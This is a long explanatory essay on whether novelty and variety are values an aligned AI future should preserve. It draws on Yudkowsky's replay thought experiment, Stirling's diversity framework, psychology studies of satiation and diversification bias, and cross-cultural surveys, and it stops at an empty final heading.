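# Novelty and Variety as Values an Aligned Future Might Preserve

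## What novelty and variety are, and why they matter to the debate on AI alignment

Novelty is how new a thing is to a person or to the world. Variety depends on how many different kinds a collection or sequence contains, how evenly it is divided among them and how much the kinds differ. People look for both in food, music, work and company. Both also figure in the debate on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually value, because of a short thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long written about the dangers of AI.

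Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, imagines a mind that holds almost everything humans value and lacks only boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. This mind settles on one highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time, throughout the part of the universe it could ever affect. The scenario need not involve any pain, and the mind, which can't get bored, would consider it close to ideal.

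Yudkowsky draws several conclusions of differing strength. The most modest is that this future would be dull and pointless by human standards, despite all the human values still present in the mind that made it. A stronger one is that value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless. He doesn't think every loss would do this, but he gives two further cases that he thinks would. In one, a mind keeps the feelings people enjoy but drops their link to anything outside it, so that it feels it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. In the other, a machine without consciousness makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though he admits he doesn't know whether such a machine is possible. His strongest claim is that any future not shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality will contain almost nothing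 of worth. The replay case can't establish this by itself, since it shows at most that one omission would be ruinous, and Yudkowsky says that the full defence runs through three quarters of his earlier blog posts. It is still disputed whether the scenario shows that value is fragile at all.

He says he would welcome a galaxy of strange, nonhuman beings with pleasures he could never share. But he argues that such a galaxy won't come about unless something that wants it sets out to build it.

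Yudkowsky explains why a very intelligent mind might not notice monotony and fix it by appealing to a standard trade-off in AI between exploration (searching for better options) and exploitation (using the best option found so far). A mind that tries to get as much as possible of some fixed thing has reason to search only while it expects searching to get it more of that thing. After that, it does best to repeat its best option. Humans get bored and want something new even when there is nothing left to gain by looking, and Yudkowsky calls this boredom "just a particular algorithm that evolution coughed out into us". If he is right, greater intelligence gives a mind no reason to acquire human boredom.

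### Novelty, variety within a life and variety across lives

The entry *complexity of value* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, retells the story with small changes. In this version the missing value is novelty, and a whole population, instead of one mind, replays a single optimal experience forever. Someone could object to one of these futures for reasons that don't apply to the other.

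Whether an experience is novel depends on whose past it is compared with. A reader who opens *Middlemarch* for the first time finds it new, though the world has had it since the 1870s. It also depends on whether that past includes everything someone has experienced or only what they remember. If the mind in the scenario wiped its memory before each replay, every run would feel new even though the mind had already had the experience a billion times. Yudkowsky would not count that feeling as novelty. He calls the future of the mind with the false discoveries boring and repetitive because its sense of novelty is untrue.

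Variety within a life concerns all of its experiences taken together. It can occur without novelty, as when a family rotates the same seven dinners and eats varied meals every week but nothing new after the first. Novelty can also occur with little variety. For example, an organist might write a new fugue every Sunday but never any other kind of piece.

Variety across lives is how much people's lives differ from one another. If a thousand hermits each spend fifty years repeating a single prayer, and each has a different prayer, their lives differ but no single life has any variety. If a thousand perfect copies of one person instead all live through the same eventful and surprising century, each life is as varied as a life can be, but all the lives are identical. This second world is a monoculture, meaning a world made up almost wholly of identical copies of one life or experience. Someone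 who cares only about variety within lives would not object to it, but Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) sets out a formal theory that rewards variety across lives.

The replay future lacks novelty and both sorts of variety, but it also lacks learning and any project that takes longer than the replayed experience. A reader who recoils from it therefore doesn't yet know which of these absences they are reacting to.

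### Kinds, balance and disparity

In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) looked at how ecologists, economists and many others use the word "diversity" and argued that they all combine the same three properties: the number of kinds, the balance among them, and their disparity, meaning how different the kinds are from each other. (Stirling calls the number of kinds "variety", which is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word.) Increasing any one of these while the other two stay fixed increases diversity, so "more varied" can describe several different changes.

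Someone who goes to ten string quartet concerts, one opera and one jazz night in a season hears three kinds of music, but the balance is poor, with shares of 10/12, 1/12 and 1/12. A season with four of each is more varied because the three kinds have equal shares. Four concerts of early Haydn quartets, four of late Haydn quartets and four of Mozart quartets would also be three kinds in equal shares. But most listeners would call that season less varied than the one split equally among quartets, opera and jazz, because its kinds are so similar.

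Stirling's examples show that no one property is enough to measure diversity. Twenty varieties of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. An energy supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may reasonably count as less diverse than an equal mix of three more similar ones. Counting kinds also requires deciding which differences make a new kind, which is already a judgement about disparity. Stirling doubts that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely robust way, since the weights are open to choice.

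The replay scenario scores lowest on every measure because it has only one kind, which makes up the whole, and so there is no distance between kinds. A mind could instead change one imperceptible detail on each run. If every difference made a new kind, that future would have an astronomical number of kinds in perfect balance, and only its disparity would stay near zero. Anyone who wants to rule out the replay future has to rule out this one too, and a rule against exact repetition would still allow it.

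### Wanting variety for its own sake

Variety has instrumental value when it is good for what it brings about. For example, a mixed set of tools gets more jobs done, and a mixed diet is more likely to supply what the body needs. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the difference with a chain of questions. If we ask why it is good to help someone, then why the answer to that is good, and so on, we eventually reach something we can only say is good in itself. The article also reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's long list of such goods, which includes "adventure and novelty" alongside knowledge, friendship and beauty. The list is one philosopher's view and doesn't show how many people would agree.

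Many philosophers write "intrinsic value" where others write "final value", but the distinction matters for novelty. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and strictly, that value is intrinsic only if it comes from the thing's own internal properties. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, borrow the example of Napoleon's hat, which people may prize for its own sake even though it would be just another hat without its relation to Napoleon. Novelty also depends on a relation. The tenth replay of an experience can match the first in every internal detail and be stale only because nine came before it. Newness can therefore give an experience final value without being intrinsic to it.

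We can test whether variety has final value by removing the instrumental reasons for valuing it and seeing whether any value is left. The replay scenario removes many of those reasons, since the mind has finished its search and doesn't suffer from monotony. Baum and Owe, who work on global catastrophic risk, try to remove them more completely. They imagine that the universe is about to be destroyed and humanity can save one capsule, which nobody will ever open. It can hold either a cup, a ball and a shoe, or three cups. They favour the mixed load, even when they replace the household objects with things known only to differ from one another. They make clear that they are reporting their own intuitions, though they expect others to share them.

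Variety is also an odd thing to want, because no single item can have it. Baum and Owe point out that it makes no sense to ask how diverse a frog is (leaving aside the microbes in its gut), but it does make sense to ask how diverse a frog and a human are together. A structural preference is a preference about the makeup of a whole set or sequence rather than any one item in it, such as wanting a varied life or wanting a holiday to end on its best day.

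Economists' usual models of choice over time leave no room for such preferences. They assume that a sequence is worth the sum of its parts:

V(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = v(x₁) + v(x₂) + … + v(xₙ)

Suppose each experience x has a score v(x) that doesn't depend on what comes before or after it, and a sequence of experiences is worth the sum of its scores. If one experience, b, has the highest score, then no sequence of n experiences can be worth more than b repeated n times, which is worth n × v(b). Replaying b is therefore the best choice under this formula, provided that a repeat takes no more resources than any other experience. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, tested the assumption that scores are independent and found it false when people chose between explicitly defined sequences. That condition matters because people who judge outcomes one at a time may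 never think about the sequence.

### Whether the preference deserves to last

People want many things that they would rather not want, or would stop wanting if they knew more. Reflective endorsement tests whether someone still holds a preference after learning where it comes from and what it implies. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard discusses the method in *Reflective Endorsement*, one of The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, and traces its modern form to David Hume. Her subject is morality, and the method addresses people's fear that the true explanation of their moral beliefs might deprive those beliefs of their force. By this method, if people who know the explanation still endorse what morality requires of them, then morality has a real claim on them.

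The test applies naturally to boredom, because there is already an explanation that could undermine its value. Evolution may have given people a taste for novelty only because it made their ancestors explore, in which case it is unclear why they should keep the taste once exploring has nothing more to offer. Yudkowsky accepts the evolutionary story and keeps the value anyway. Korsgaard's lecture suggests that defending it can be circular. She retells an old joke about a child who is glad he dislikes spinach, since if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't stand it. Defending boredom on the ground that endless repetition would be boring is circular in the same way. Korsgaard thinks Hume's defence of justice avoids this problem, because other people's disapproval distresses a wrongdoer whatever he thinks of morality, so injustice harms him. The mind in the replay scenario suffers no such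 harm, so a defence of variety needs a different reason.

### What an aligned system would have to get right

Aligning an AI system means making the goals it acts on match what people want or value. Designers can try to write down an objective for the system to pursue, or they can have it learn people's values from what they choose, compare and rate. In an early paper on the subject, Muehlhauser and Helm warn that a machine that improves itself might grow too powerful for anyone to stop, and that the result could be disastrous if its goals differed from ours. Yudkowsky, whom the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in the essay *An even deeper atheism*, sets an extreme standard for a system that nobody could correct afterwards. It must want "exactly what we extrapolated-want", that is, what people would want after reflection. If that includes a taste for variety, leaving it out could be a permanent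 mistake. Including it wrongly would also be a mistake, since a varied future may contain less happiness than the most efficient repetitive one.

How much the preference for novelty and variety matters to alignment depends first on whether it is real and widely shared. Carlsmith reports that various friends of his endorse values on which repeating the best experience forever is fine, though he admits that he moves in strange circles. It also depends on whether the preference survives reflection, for most people or only for some. Carlsmith calls the hope that human values will converge on reflection a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

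Even if a preference for variety survives, it might apply only within a single life. Is a world of different lives better than a world of copies if nobody in it is better off? If so, how much happiness would be worth giving up for that variety? Baum and Owe imagine a genie, modeled on advanced AI, that can rearrange the entire cosmos, and ask whether it should fill the universe with copies of whatever pattern holds the most wellbeing. One of them would use diversity only to break ties between equally good outcomes, while the other would give it a small weight of its own.

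If people do want variety on reflection, in their own lives or in the world at large, someone still has to write that preference into an objective that doesn't allow a billion near-identical replays of the same experience, or find choices and ratings from which a system could learn it. Finding suitable data is difficult because most choices and ratings record what people think of one item at a time.

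## How repetition changes enjoyment

Choices can also mislead because people often pick more variety than they go on to enjoy. Psychologists discovered this by comparing the snacks, songs, films and photographs people chose with how much they later enjoyed them. To see where the choices go wrong, we first need to know how repetition changes enjoyment.

### Satiation and recovery

Most responses weaken when their cause keeps recurring. Someone who moves in beside a railway line soon stops noticing the trains, which psychologists call habituation. Satiation is a similar weakening of enjoyment. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, describe an experiment in which people heard a 45-second sample of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession. They enjoyed it at first, but clearly less after only six plays.

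Satiation usually wears off with time, and this changes how much variety a person should want. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, explain why with a standard economic model. It ranks bundles of two goods by the quantity

a₁q₁ʳ + a₂q₂ʳ

Here q₁ and q₂ are the amounts of each good, a₁ and a₂ are how much the person likes each one to begin with, and r is a number between 0 and 1. When r is low, satiation is strong and each further unit of a good adds much less than the one before. When r is 1, there is no satiation and every unit adds as much as the first.

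Suppose someone scores an orange at 1 and a candy bar at 0.8, and is going to eat two items. One of each is worth 1.8. Two oranges are worth 2^r, where a lower r means more satiation. If r is 0.5 when there is no gap between the items, two oranges are worth about 1.41, so the mixture is better. Read and Loewenstein assume that satiation fades exponentially, so r climbs towards 1 as the gap grows. If the distance between r and 1 halves every day, then with a one-day gap r is 0.75 and two oranges are worth about 1.68, still less than the mixture. With a two-day gap, r is 0.875 and two oranges are worth about 1.83, so eating an orange both times is better.

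With a long enough gap, the model reduces to the simple sum that economists usually assume, and the best plan is to have the favourite every time. So satiation that wears off is a reason to space things out, and a reason for variety only when someone can't or won't wait. Even then, rotating a few good experiences might be enough, which is far less variety than people who object to the replay future seem to want.

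Galak and colleagues used music to test how spacing affects enjoyment. They had 106 people pick their three favourite songs from a list of 21, then played each person nine tracks, either the top favourite every time or a random mix of all three. When the songs ran back to back, people enjoyed the mix more. When there was a minute between songs, they enjoyed the single favourite more, and their ratings of it no longer fell measurably from one play to the next. However, people enjoyed the spaced sessions less overall. A minute may be enough for enjoyment of a song to recover, but some pleasures take longer, such as eating after a large meal.

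Shopping records are also consistent with real satiation. *Variety-Seeking Behavior in Consumption* (Zhang, 2022) reviews 61 articles, including one in which Inman tracked almost 2,000 shoppers' purchases of tortilla chips and cake mixes over three years. The shoppers switched flavours more than brands, as we'd expect if they were getting tired of a taste.

### When repetition raises liking

Repetition can also make people like things more. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported experiments in which people were shown nonsense words, invented characters that looked Chinese, and photographs of strangers. Some items appeared as many as 25 times and others only once or never. The more often people had seen an item, the more favourably they rated it. This is called the mere exposure effect because people came to like the item more without any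 reward or new information. In 1989, Robert Bornstein pooled more than 200 later experiments and found the effect reliable, though stronger when the repeated items were mixed in with others.

Repetition can also make people like a food more. In an experiment by Kahneman and Snell that Read and Loewenstein describe, people ate a bowl of yogurt while listening to the same piece of music for seven days in a row. On the first day they predicted they would like both much less by the seventh. They ended up liking the yogurt more, and their liking for the music fell less than they had expected.

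Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity and art, proposed in the early 1970s a single curve that could explain why repetition sometimes increases enjoyment and sometimes reduces it. He thought that how pleasant something is depends on how much it arouses us, and that novelty, complexity and surprise all increase arousal. Too little arousal is dull and too much is unpleasant, so pleasure peaks somewhere in between and its graph is an upside-down U. Each repetition makes a thing less novel and so less arousing. A very strange piece of music starts off too arousing, becomes more pleasant as it grows familiar, and gets dull only later. A simple jingle may start at the peak or not be arousing enough to reach it, in which case every further hearing makes it less pleasant.

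In Berlyne's experiments, simple images became less pleasant with repetition, while complex ones declined less or became more pleasant. Matthew Montoya and colleagues (2017) combined 268 curves from 81 articles on mere exposure and found that liking tends to rise and then fall. Berlyne's theory has been less successful at explaining why people prefer some pictures to others. Colin Martindale and colleagues (1990) found that a picture's meaningfulness predicted people's preferences better than the properties Berlyne had stressed. The rise-and-fall curve is therefore more useful for describing the effects of repetition than as a general theory of taste.

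### What boredom is for

Boredom differs from satiation, since people can be bored by a lecture they've never heard before and can have enough cake without being bored. Psychologists tend to treat boredom as a signal that something is wrong with what a person is doing, but they disagree about what causes it.

John Eastwood and colleagues, in *The Unengaged Mind* (2012), tie boredom to attention. On their account, a bored person wants to be absorbed in something satisfying but can't be. In an older experiment that supports this, Robin Damrad-Frye and James Laird (1989) had people listen to a recorded article, some with a television playing in the next room. People found the recording more boring when the television was just loud enough to distract them without their noticing it than when there was no noise or the noise was obvious. They seem to have noticed their attention wandering and blamed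 the recording.

Other psychologists stress meaning. Wijnand van Tilburg and Eric Igou (2012) found that people felt less challenged and saw what they were doing as more pointless when they were bored than when they were sad, angry or frustrated. In *Boring Thoughts and Bored Minds*, Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson (2018) argue that failing attention and missing meaning can each cause boredom on its own, and that a task can be boring because it is too hard as well as because it is too easy.

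Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2013) instead connect boredom to opportunity cost, meaning the value of whatever else a person could be doing. If they are right, the same activity should be more boring when attractive alternatives are nearby. Andriy Struk and colleagues (2020) tested this by leaving people alone with their thoughts, either in a bare room or in one containing things like a laptop and a puzzle that they weren't allowed to use. People in the second room were more bored.

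If boredom is only a response to forgone alternatives, a mind that has already found its best option has no reason to be bored. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that a finished search leaves no reason to explore. If boredom is instead a response to a lack of meaning, repetition need not be boring. A pianist may practise the same scale for an hour without boredom because it serves a purpose. A new game may still be tedious if it serves no purpose. On this view, a person who wants a future without boredom is asking for purpose at least as much as variety.

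### Planning for more variety than one wants

The best-known evidence that people misjudge variety is an experiment by Itamar Simonson (1990), which Read and Loewenstein describe. Simonson had people choose a snack for each of three days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose each snack on the day. Read and Loewenstein call this gap the diversification bias.

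They repeated the experiment with 378 students and six snacks, including Snickers bars, peanuts and tortilla chips, at weekly intervals. They gave each student a score from 1 to 3 for the number of different snacks chosen. Students who chose one at a time averaged 1.61, and those who chose all at once 2.27.

Read and Loewenstein tested several possible good reasons for planning variety. If the students were unsure what they liked, tasting every snack beforehand should have reduced the variety they chose, but the average was 2.29. If they wanted to learn about the snacks, promising them a sample of each one straight after choosing should also have reduced it. Their average was 2.14, not reliably different. Students choosing one at a time might also have wanted variety but forgotten their earlier picks. Telling them about all three choices and showing them their earlier ones raised their average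 only to 1.66.

When the later snacks arrived, Read and Loewenstein asked the students who had planned ahead whether they would now prefer something else. Many did, and of the 37 who changed their minds at least once, 31 wanted less variety than they had planned. Random changes among six snacks would mostly have increased variety. Even so, calling the original plan a mistake assumes that the right standard is what people want when they eat, and someone who cares about the whole sequence might disagree.

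Read and Loewenstein think that one cause is "time contraction", in which people planning ahead treat long gaps as short. In the example with the oranges, someone who treats a two-day gap as one day will choose the mixture when two oranges would have been better. The order of the snacks fits this explanation. When students planned two snacks of one kind and one of another, 65% put the single one in the middle, as if they needed a break from their favourite, compared with only 28% of those choosing one at a time.

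They also tested the idea by making the length of the gap more obvious. In a hypothetical choice, graduate students who planned three daily snacks and then three weekly ones chose an average of 2.32 kinds for the daily snacks and 1.90 for the weekly ones. Students who planned the weekly snacks first chose 2.17 kinds, almost as many as they then chose for consecutive days. So people seemed to take a week's gap into account only after thinking about a shorter one. When 61 students chose real snacks, the two groups' weekly choices differed in the same direction, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

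Time contraction can't be the whole explanation, because people also choose more variety when the timing is the same. On Halloween in 1993, 38 children visited two neighbouring houses that offered the same two similar chocolate bars. All 13 children who took two bars at one house chose one of each. Of the 25 who took one bar at each house, only 12 ended up with one of each. Every child left with two bars to eat whenever they liked, so satiation should have mattered equally in both groups. Read and Loewenstein conclude that people treat choices differently when they make them as a package, an effect the researchers call choice bracketing. The sample was small, and the direction each child was walking determined their group.

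Choosing items as a package doesn't always lead to more variety, though. *Bundle Selection and Variety Seeking* finds that people choose more variety when they assemble a bundle item by item than when they pick a ready-made one. There are 16 possible sequences for choosing four flowers one by one from roses and tulips, and 14 of them produce a mixed bouquet. A florist displaying every possible bouquet would have only five, three of them mixed. The paper attributes part of the extra variety in self-made bundles to the larger share of sequences that produce a mix, especially for people who like the flowers about equally. Some of the variety people choose may thus come from how the options are presented.

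Later experiments support the diversification bias but show its limits. Read, Antonides and colleagues (2001), in *Which Is Better*, had people choose audio tracks to hear in sequence. People liked the sets with little variety most, but were more likely to choose varied sets when they chose all the tracks at once. Galak and colleagues asked 70 students to make playlists of ten classical pieces. Students who planned ahead chose more variety than those who chose as they went, and enjoyed their playlists less, but only when two-minute gaps separated the pieces. When the music was continuous, planners chose about as much variety as the others. A third experiment, with photographs and gaps of up to 90 seconds, showed a similar but weaker pattern. Time contraction predicts this pattern, because people who plan ahead imagine the gaps as short, which is accurate when the gaps are short.

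In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, Wong and Feldman (2025) reran seven studies of choice bracketing with 896 Americans and reproduced six. In one, people scheduled pleasant and tedious jobs over two Saturdays, and those who planned all the jobs together spread the pleasant ones out more. The seven studies did not include the snack and Halloween experiments, so the replications are good evidence for bracketing in general but only indirect evidence for the diversification bias.

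People may make the same mistake when they choose for others. Read and Loewenstein describe a party where the host had bought several kinds of beer. The guests quickly finished one brand, which was also the host's favourite, and left plenty of the others. Anyone planning a future for other people could make the host's mistake on a much larger scale.

### Repeats that turn out better than expected

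People underestimate how much they will enjoy repeating an experience, even one they have just had. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies with 3,356 participants in total. In the first three, people visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. Enjoyment sometimes fell the second time, but in all three studies people enjoyed the repeat more than the predictors expected. People enjoyed the museum exhibit as much on the second visit as on the first, according to Chicago Booth's *Time May Be the Best Treatment for Jealousy*, which also covers O'Brien's research.

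In another of the studies, people watched a short virtual walking tour of a city and then chose between seeing it again and touring a new city. Chicago Booth reports that 92% chose the new city, and that most would give up some of their payment for it, about 12% on average. O'Brien found that the repeat would have been as enjoyable as the new option in one such situation and more enjoyable in another.

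O'Brien considered two explanations for why people enjoy repeating an experience more than they expect. They might forget that familiarity is itself pleasant, as in the mere exposure effect, or they might not realise how much they missed the first time. The evidence favoured the second explanation. The size of people's error depended on how complex the material was, and the novelty they discovered the second time accounted for much of their unexpected enjoyment.

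The repeats were enjoyable largely because people noticed new things each time, which complicates any lesson for the replay future. A mind that had already noticed everything in its one experience would have nothing left to discover. In Berlyne's terms, people can return to a rich work many times before it becomes dull, but not necessarily forever. The Citizen's *You’re more likely to enjoy something the second time around, study finds* reports that O'Brien also said the new option is often the better one. The point was only that people can overlook how good and how cheap a repeat might be.

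A long break can also put people off returning to something they love. Hagen and O'Brien (2025), in *Lost time undermines return behavior*, found this effect in five experiments, contrary to the natural assumption that people return sooner the longer they have gone without. People may therefore turn to something else even when their satiation has had plenty of time to fade.

### Variety that enjoyment doesn't explain

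People enjoy a mix of songs when there are no gaps between them because they do tire of repetition. They also overestimate how much they will tire, which explains much of the extra variety they plan. But neither effect explains all the variety people choose. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, found that people switch to things they like less even when they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite more. They found no evidence for one possible defence of switching, that a weaker song makes the next good one sound better.

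In *A Variety of Effects*, Brown and Feinberg (2004) reanalyse the data from one of these experiments. On 20 occasions, 59 people chose a song to hear, sometimes from three songs and sometimes from six. The larger sets added three songs that the person had already rated poorly, and Ratner and colleagues expected nobody to pick them. Yet people chose their favourite 49.9% of the time from three songs and 35.3% of the time from six. According to the original analysis, they had not become satiated with their top songs, though Brown and Feinberg found that ratings fell as people heard a song more often.

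Brown and Feinberg estimate that, after adjusting for which songs people picked, the same song scored about 12 points higher out of 100 when it came from the larger set. If so, having more options can make people enjoy what they choose more, even though it leads them to choose worse options. The estimate comes from a working paper and depends on a statistical model of how people choose, so it is weaker evidence than the choices themselves.

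Ratner and colleagues also found that, in retrospect, people rated varied sequences that included less-liked items above sequences of only better-liked items, even though they had enjoyed the varied ones less at the time. Someone who chooses based on these memories would then keep choosing variety without enjoying it more.

Some people want variety for reasons that have little to do with pleasure. Keinan and Kivetz (2010) propose that people collect unusual experiences to build an "experiential CV" because they want to use their time productively. Ariely's *Sequential Variety-Seeking in Group Settings* draws on evidence from restaurants and bars, and reports that groups at a table ordered more varied dishes than chance would predict. In a related study, people chose wines partly to learn about them and partly to appear unique. Zhang's review adds that novices choose variety to look like experts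 and that sleepy shoppers choose it to stay awake. How much variety people seek also differs between cultures.

All of these motives make variety valuable as a means to something else, so they don't show that anyone wants it for its own sake. The memory result is a better candidate for a structural preference, because people judged the whole sequence differently from how they had felt during it. They may have cared about its variety, or they may have misremembered how much they enjoyed it. Researchers could test this by showing people their own ratings and asking whether they would still choose the varied sequence.

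## How much people in different cultures want novelty and variety

Shigehiro Oishi, a psychologist who studies well-being, has asked people in several countries how much variety they want in their lives as a whole, which we can't infer from their choices of snacks and songs. His questions compare three kinds of good life. In his account, a happy life offers comfort, enjoyment and stability, a meaningful life offers purpose and fulfilment, and a psychologically rich life offers a variety of interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. Some of these experiences may be painful, and they needn't be expensive, since novels and music count as well as travel.

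### Choosing one kind of life

*The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire* (Oishi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) summarises a study in which 3,728 people from the United States, Japan, Korea, India, Norway, Singapore, Portugal, Germany and Angola chose their ideal life. The happy life was the most popular choice in every country, with between 49.7% and 69.9% of choices. Between 6.7% (in Singapore) and 16.8% (in Germany) chose the psychologically rich life. *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful* (Wirz, Eden and colleagues, 2025) puts the average at about 14%.

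The meaningful life usually came second, chosen by 38.5% in Singapore but only 14.2% in Korea. Quartz's *what does a good life look like* reports that more Koreans, 16%, chose the rich life. The rich life also drew 16% in Japan and India, and it was no more popular in Western or wealthier countries than elsewhere. Erin Westgate, one of the researchers, told Quartz that she didn't know why it was more popular in some countries than others.

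People who picked the rich life chose it over a happy or a meaningful one. Their choice is therefore hard to explain as an indirect way of getting comfort and pleasure, though they may have wanted richness for some other purpose, such as wisdom or personal growth.

The figures don't show how much the other six people in seven care about variety, because a forced choice records only what each person puts first. If everyone in a country valued happiness at 10 and richness at 9, nobody would pick the rich life, even though everyone would lose a great deal by going without it. The result would be the same if they valued richness at 1.

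Each option also combines several qualities. A Swedish survey that took its wording from Oishi's work described the happy life as "happy, pleasant, stable, simple and comfortable" and the rich one as "psychologically rich, eventful, interesting, dramatic and surprising". A person who likes varied books and company but hates drama has no good option. And a happy life, as most people imagine it, still includes new friends, changing seasons and children who grow up, so someone can prefer it to a dramatic life and still be unwilling to repeat one pleasant afternoon forever.

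In *Individuals' Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life*, the Swedish researchers Dahlen and Thorbjørnsen (2022) avoided one of these problems by using ratings instead of a forced choice. They asked 707 people to rate how important each kind of life was to them on a scale from 1 to 10. Richness averaged 6.46, above the midpoint but below meaning (7.36), happiness (7.68) and welfare (8.24), which covered things like health and economic security. So these people cared somewhat about richness, even if few would have put it first. Their ratings of richness were almost uncorrelated with their ratings of happiness. However, the sample came from Facebook advertisements in one country, so it can't represent the other nine.

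Todd Kashdan, a psychologist who studies curiosity, worries that the forced choice exaggerates people's interest in richness. In *Psychological Richness*, he points out that people asked by Oishi's team to describe their ideal life in their own words mentioned things like family, work, money, stability and peace. Richness mostly appeared once the researchers offered a checklist that included it. The objection is fair, but people also forget to mention things they have always had. Few would list breathable air as part of an ideal life, and someone whose days already vary may have no reason to ask for variety.

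Oishi and his colleagues also asked about regret. They asked 1,611 American adults what they regretted most, and whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or psychologically richer. About 28% said psychologically richer, as did about 35% of a Korean sample of 680 people. Both figures are well above the share who picked the psychologically rich life in any of the nine countries, perhaps because people regret what they have missed rather than what they value most. A woman who turned down a job abroad may think it would have made her life richer and still be glad she chose the happier life at home.

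### Personality and politics

Some people report much richer lives than others. In four studies, including a nationally representative American sample and one from India, Oishi and colleagues found that people who reported richer lives tended to be more extraverted, emotionally stable and open to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a taste for the unfamiliar. Openness is almost unrelated to life satisfaction, which supports the idea that richness is distinct from happiness.

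*A psychologically rich life* (Oishi and Westgate, 2021) reports that people with psychologically rich lives lean liberal. But *Differing worldviews* (Oishi, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found no overall connection between richness and conservatism in six studies in the United States and Korea. Among people with similar levels of happiness and meaning, however, those with richer lives were less conservative on average and less inclined to think the existing social order fair. An overall comparison can hide this difference because people with rich lives also tend to be happier, and happier people tend to be a little more conservative.

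These studies measured how rich a life people thought they had, which may differ from how rich a life they wanted. Kashdan mentions a 2020 study that comes closer to measuring what people want, since it links their politics to which of the three lives they value. If wanting a varied life depends on personality and outlook, people who write essays about the far future may be a poor guide to how much everyone else would miss novelty, because they are probably more curious than most.

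The questionnaire may also measure more than one thing. Kashdan describes an unreviewed reanalysis of the original data in which the items split into four or five groups, with novelty and boredom in separate groups. Zhao, Davey and Wan (2024), in *The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire in China*, found two groups of items in the answers of 1,794 high school students. A country's average score could therefore mix people who have many new experiences with people who are merely seldom bored.

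### Where stimulation ranks among other values

A much larger body of evidence comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts people's values into ten types. One is stimulation, which Andrews University's *10 Basic Value Types* summarises as the need for excitement, novelty and challenge. The Common Cause Foundation's *Values Map* (2023), which redraws one of Schwartz's diagrams, lists "daring", "variation in life" and "excitement in life" under stimulation.

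*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) brings together surveys in which people rated values as guiding principles in their lives, from -1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). On average, stimulation ranked eighth out of ten values in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, eighth among students in 54 nations, and ninth among schoolteachers in 56. Benevolence, Schwartz's term for kindness to people close to oneself, ranked first in all three. The order stayed the same for both teachers and students when the researchers weighted each region of the world equally.

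This agreement across countries suggests that a strong desire for excitement is probably the norm in few places, if any. But a low rank doesn't mean that people could happily do without variety. Hedonism, which covers pleasure and enjoying life, came seventh in all three sets of samples, just above stimulation, yet most people in Oishi's study wanted a happy life above all. Few people treat pleasure as a principle to live by, and the same may be true of variety. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the shared ranking reflects what societies need to function, which would favour helpfulness over excitement whatever people enjoy in private.

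Stimulation is also an imperfect measure of a taste for novelty. It combines variety with daring, so a cautious person who loves new music may score low on it. Schwartz counts curiosity and creativity under a different value, self-direction, which ranks second or third. People who care little for stimulation don't necessarily prefer the old ways, since tradition also ranks eighth or ninth.

### Different cultures, different uses for variety

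Culture may affect why people want variety as well as how much of it they want. In *Choice and Self-Expression*, Kim and Drolet (2003) studied how much people vary the rules they use to make choices. For example, a shopper might choose the cheapest camera, then the mid-priced toaster, then the best-known brand of kettle. Kim and Drolet found that people from cultures with different assumptions about choice and uniqueness varied their rules to different degrees.

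In their second study, Kim and Drolet showed participants magazine advertisements that presented uniqueness as either an individualist or a collectivist culture tends to see it. The advertisements affected how much variety participants sought. In the third study, participants could express themselves by listing choices they had made, and the tendency to vary rules that Kim and Drolet had found in the United States then disappeared.

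If people stop seeking variety once they have expressed themselves in another way, they were seeking it at least partly to express themselves. People who vary how they choose also don't necessarily want a varied life, since someone could use a different rule for choosing every day and still buy the same brand of coffee.

In *To seek variety or uniformity*, Yoon, Suk and colleagues (2010) tested whether Korean groups would vary their restaurant orders as Ariely's Western diners had. They collected 517 lunch and dinner order slips from two restaurants, one with 34 dishes and the other with four. To see how often diners would match by coincidence, they compared the real tables with simulated ones. The real groups chose the same dishes far more often than the simulated groups.

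The order slips alone don't prove that diners were copying each other, because friends may have similar tastes or may order the same dish so that their food arrives together. Yoon and colleagues therefore ran a field experiment. They found that people tended to follow their companions when the group's influence was evident, and that doing so didn't make them feel any worse, whereas in Western studies people who let the group sway their choices enjoyed the results less. A further comparison showed more uniformity in groups from collectivist cultures than in groups of international students from individualist ones, though only 19 of the international groups, with 54 people in total, remained after screening.

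Koreans were among the keenest on a psychologically rich life in the nine-country study, and more Koreans than Americans said that undoing their greatest regret would have made their lives richer. These results are compatible with those that seem to show Koreans wanting less variety than Americans or Europeans, because they concern variety within one person's life rather than differences between people. For example, five colleagues might all order cold noodles on Monday, stew on Tuesday and barbecue on Wednesday. Each of them eats a varied diet, even though they all eat the same dish on any given day.

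### Is novelty a basic need?

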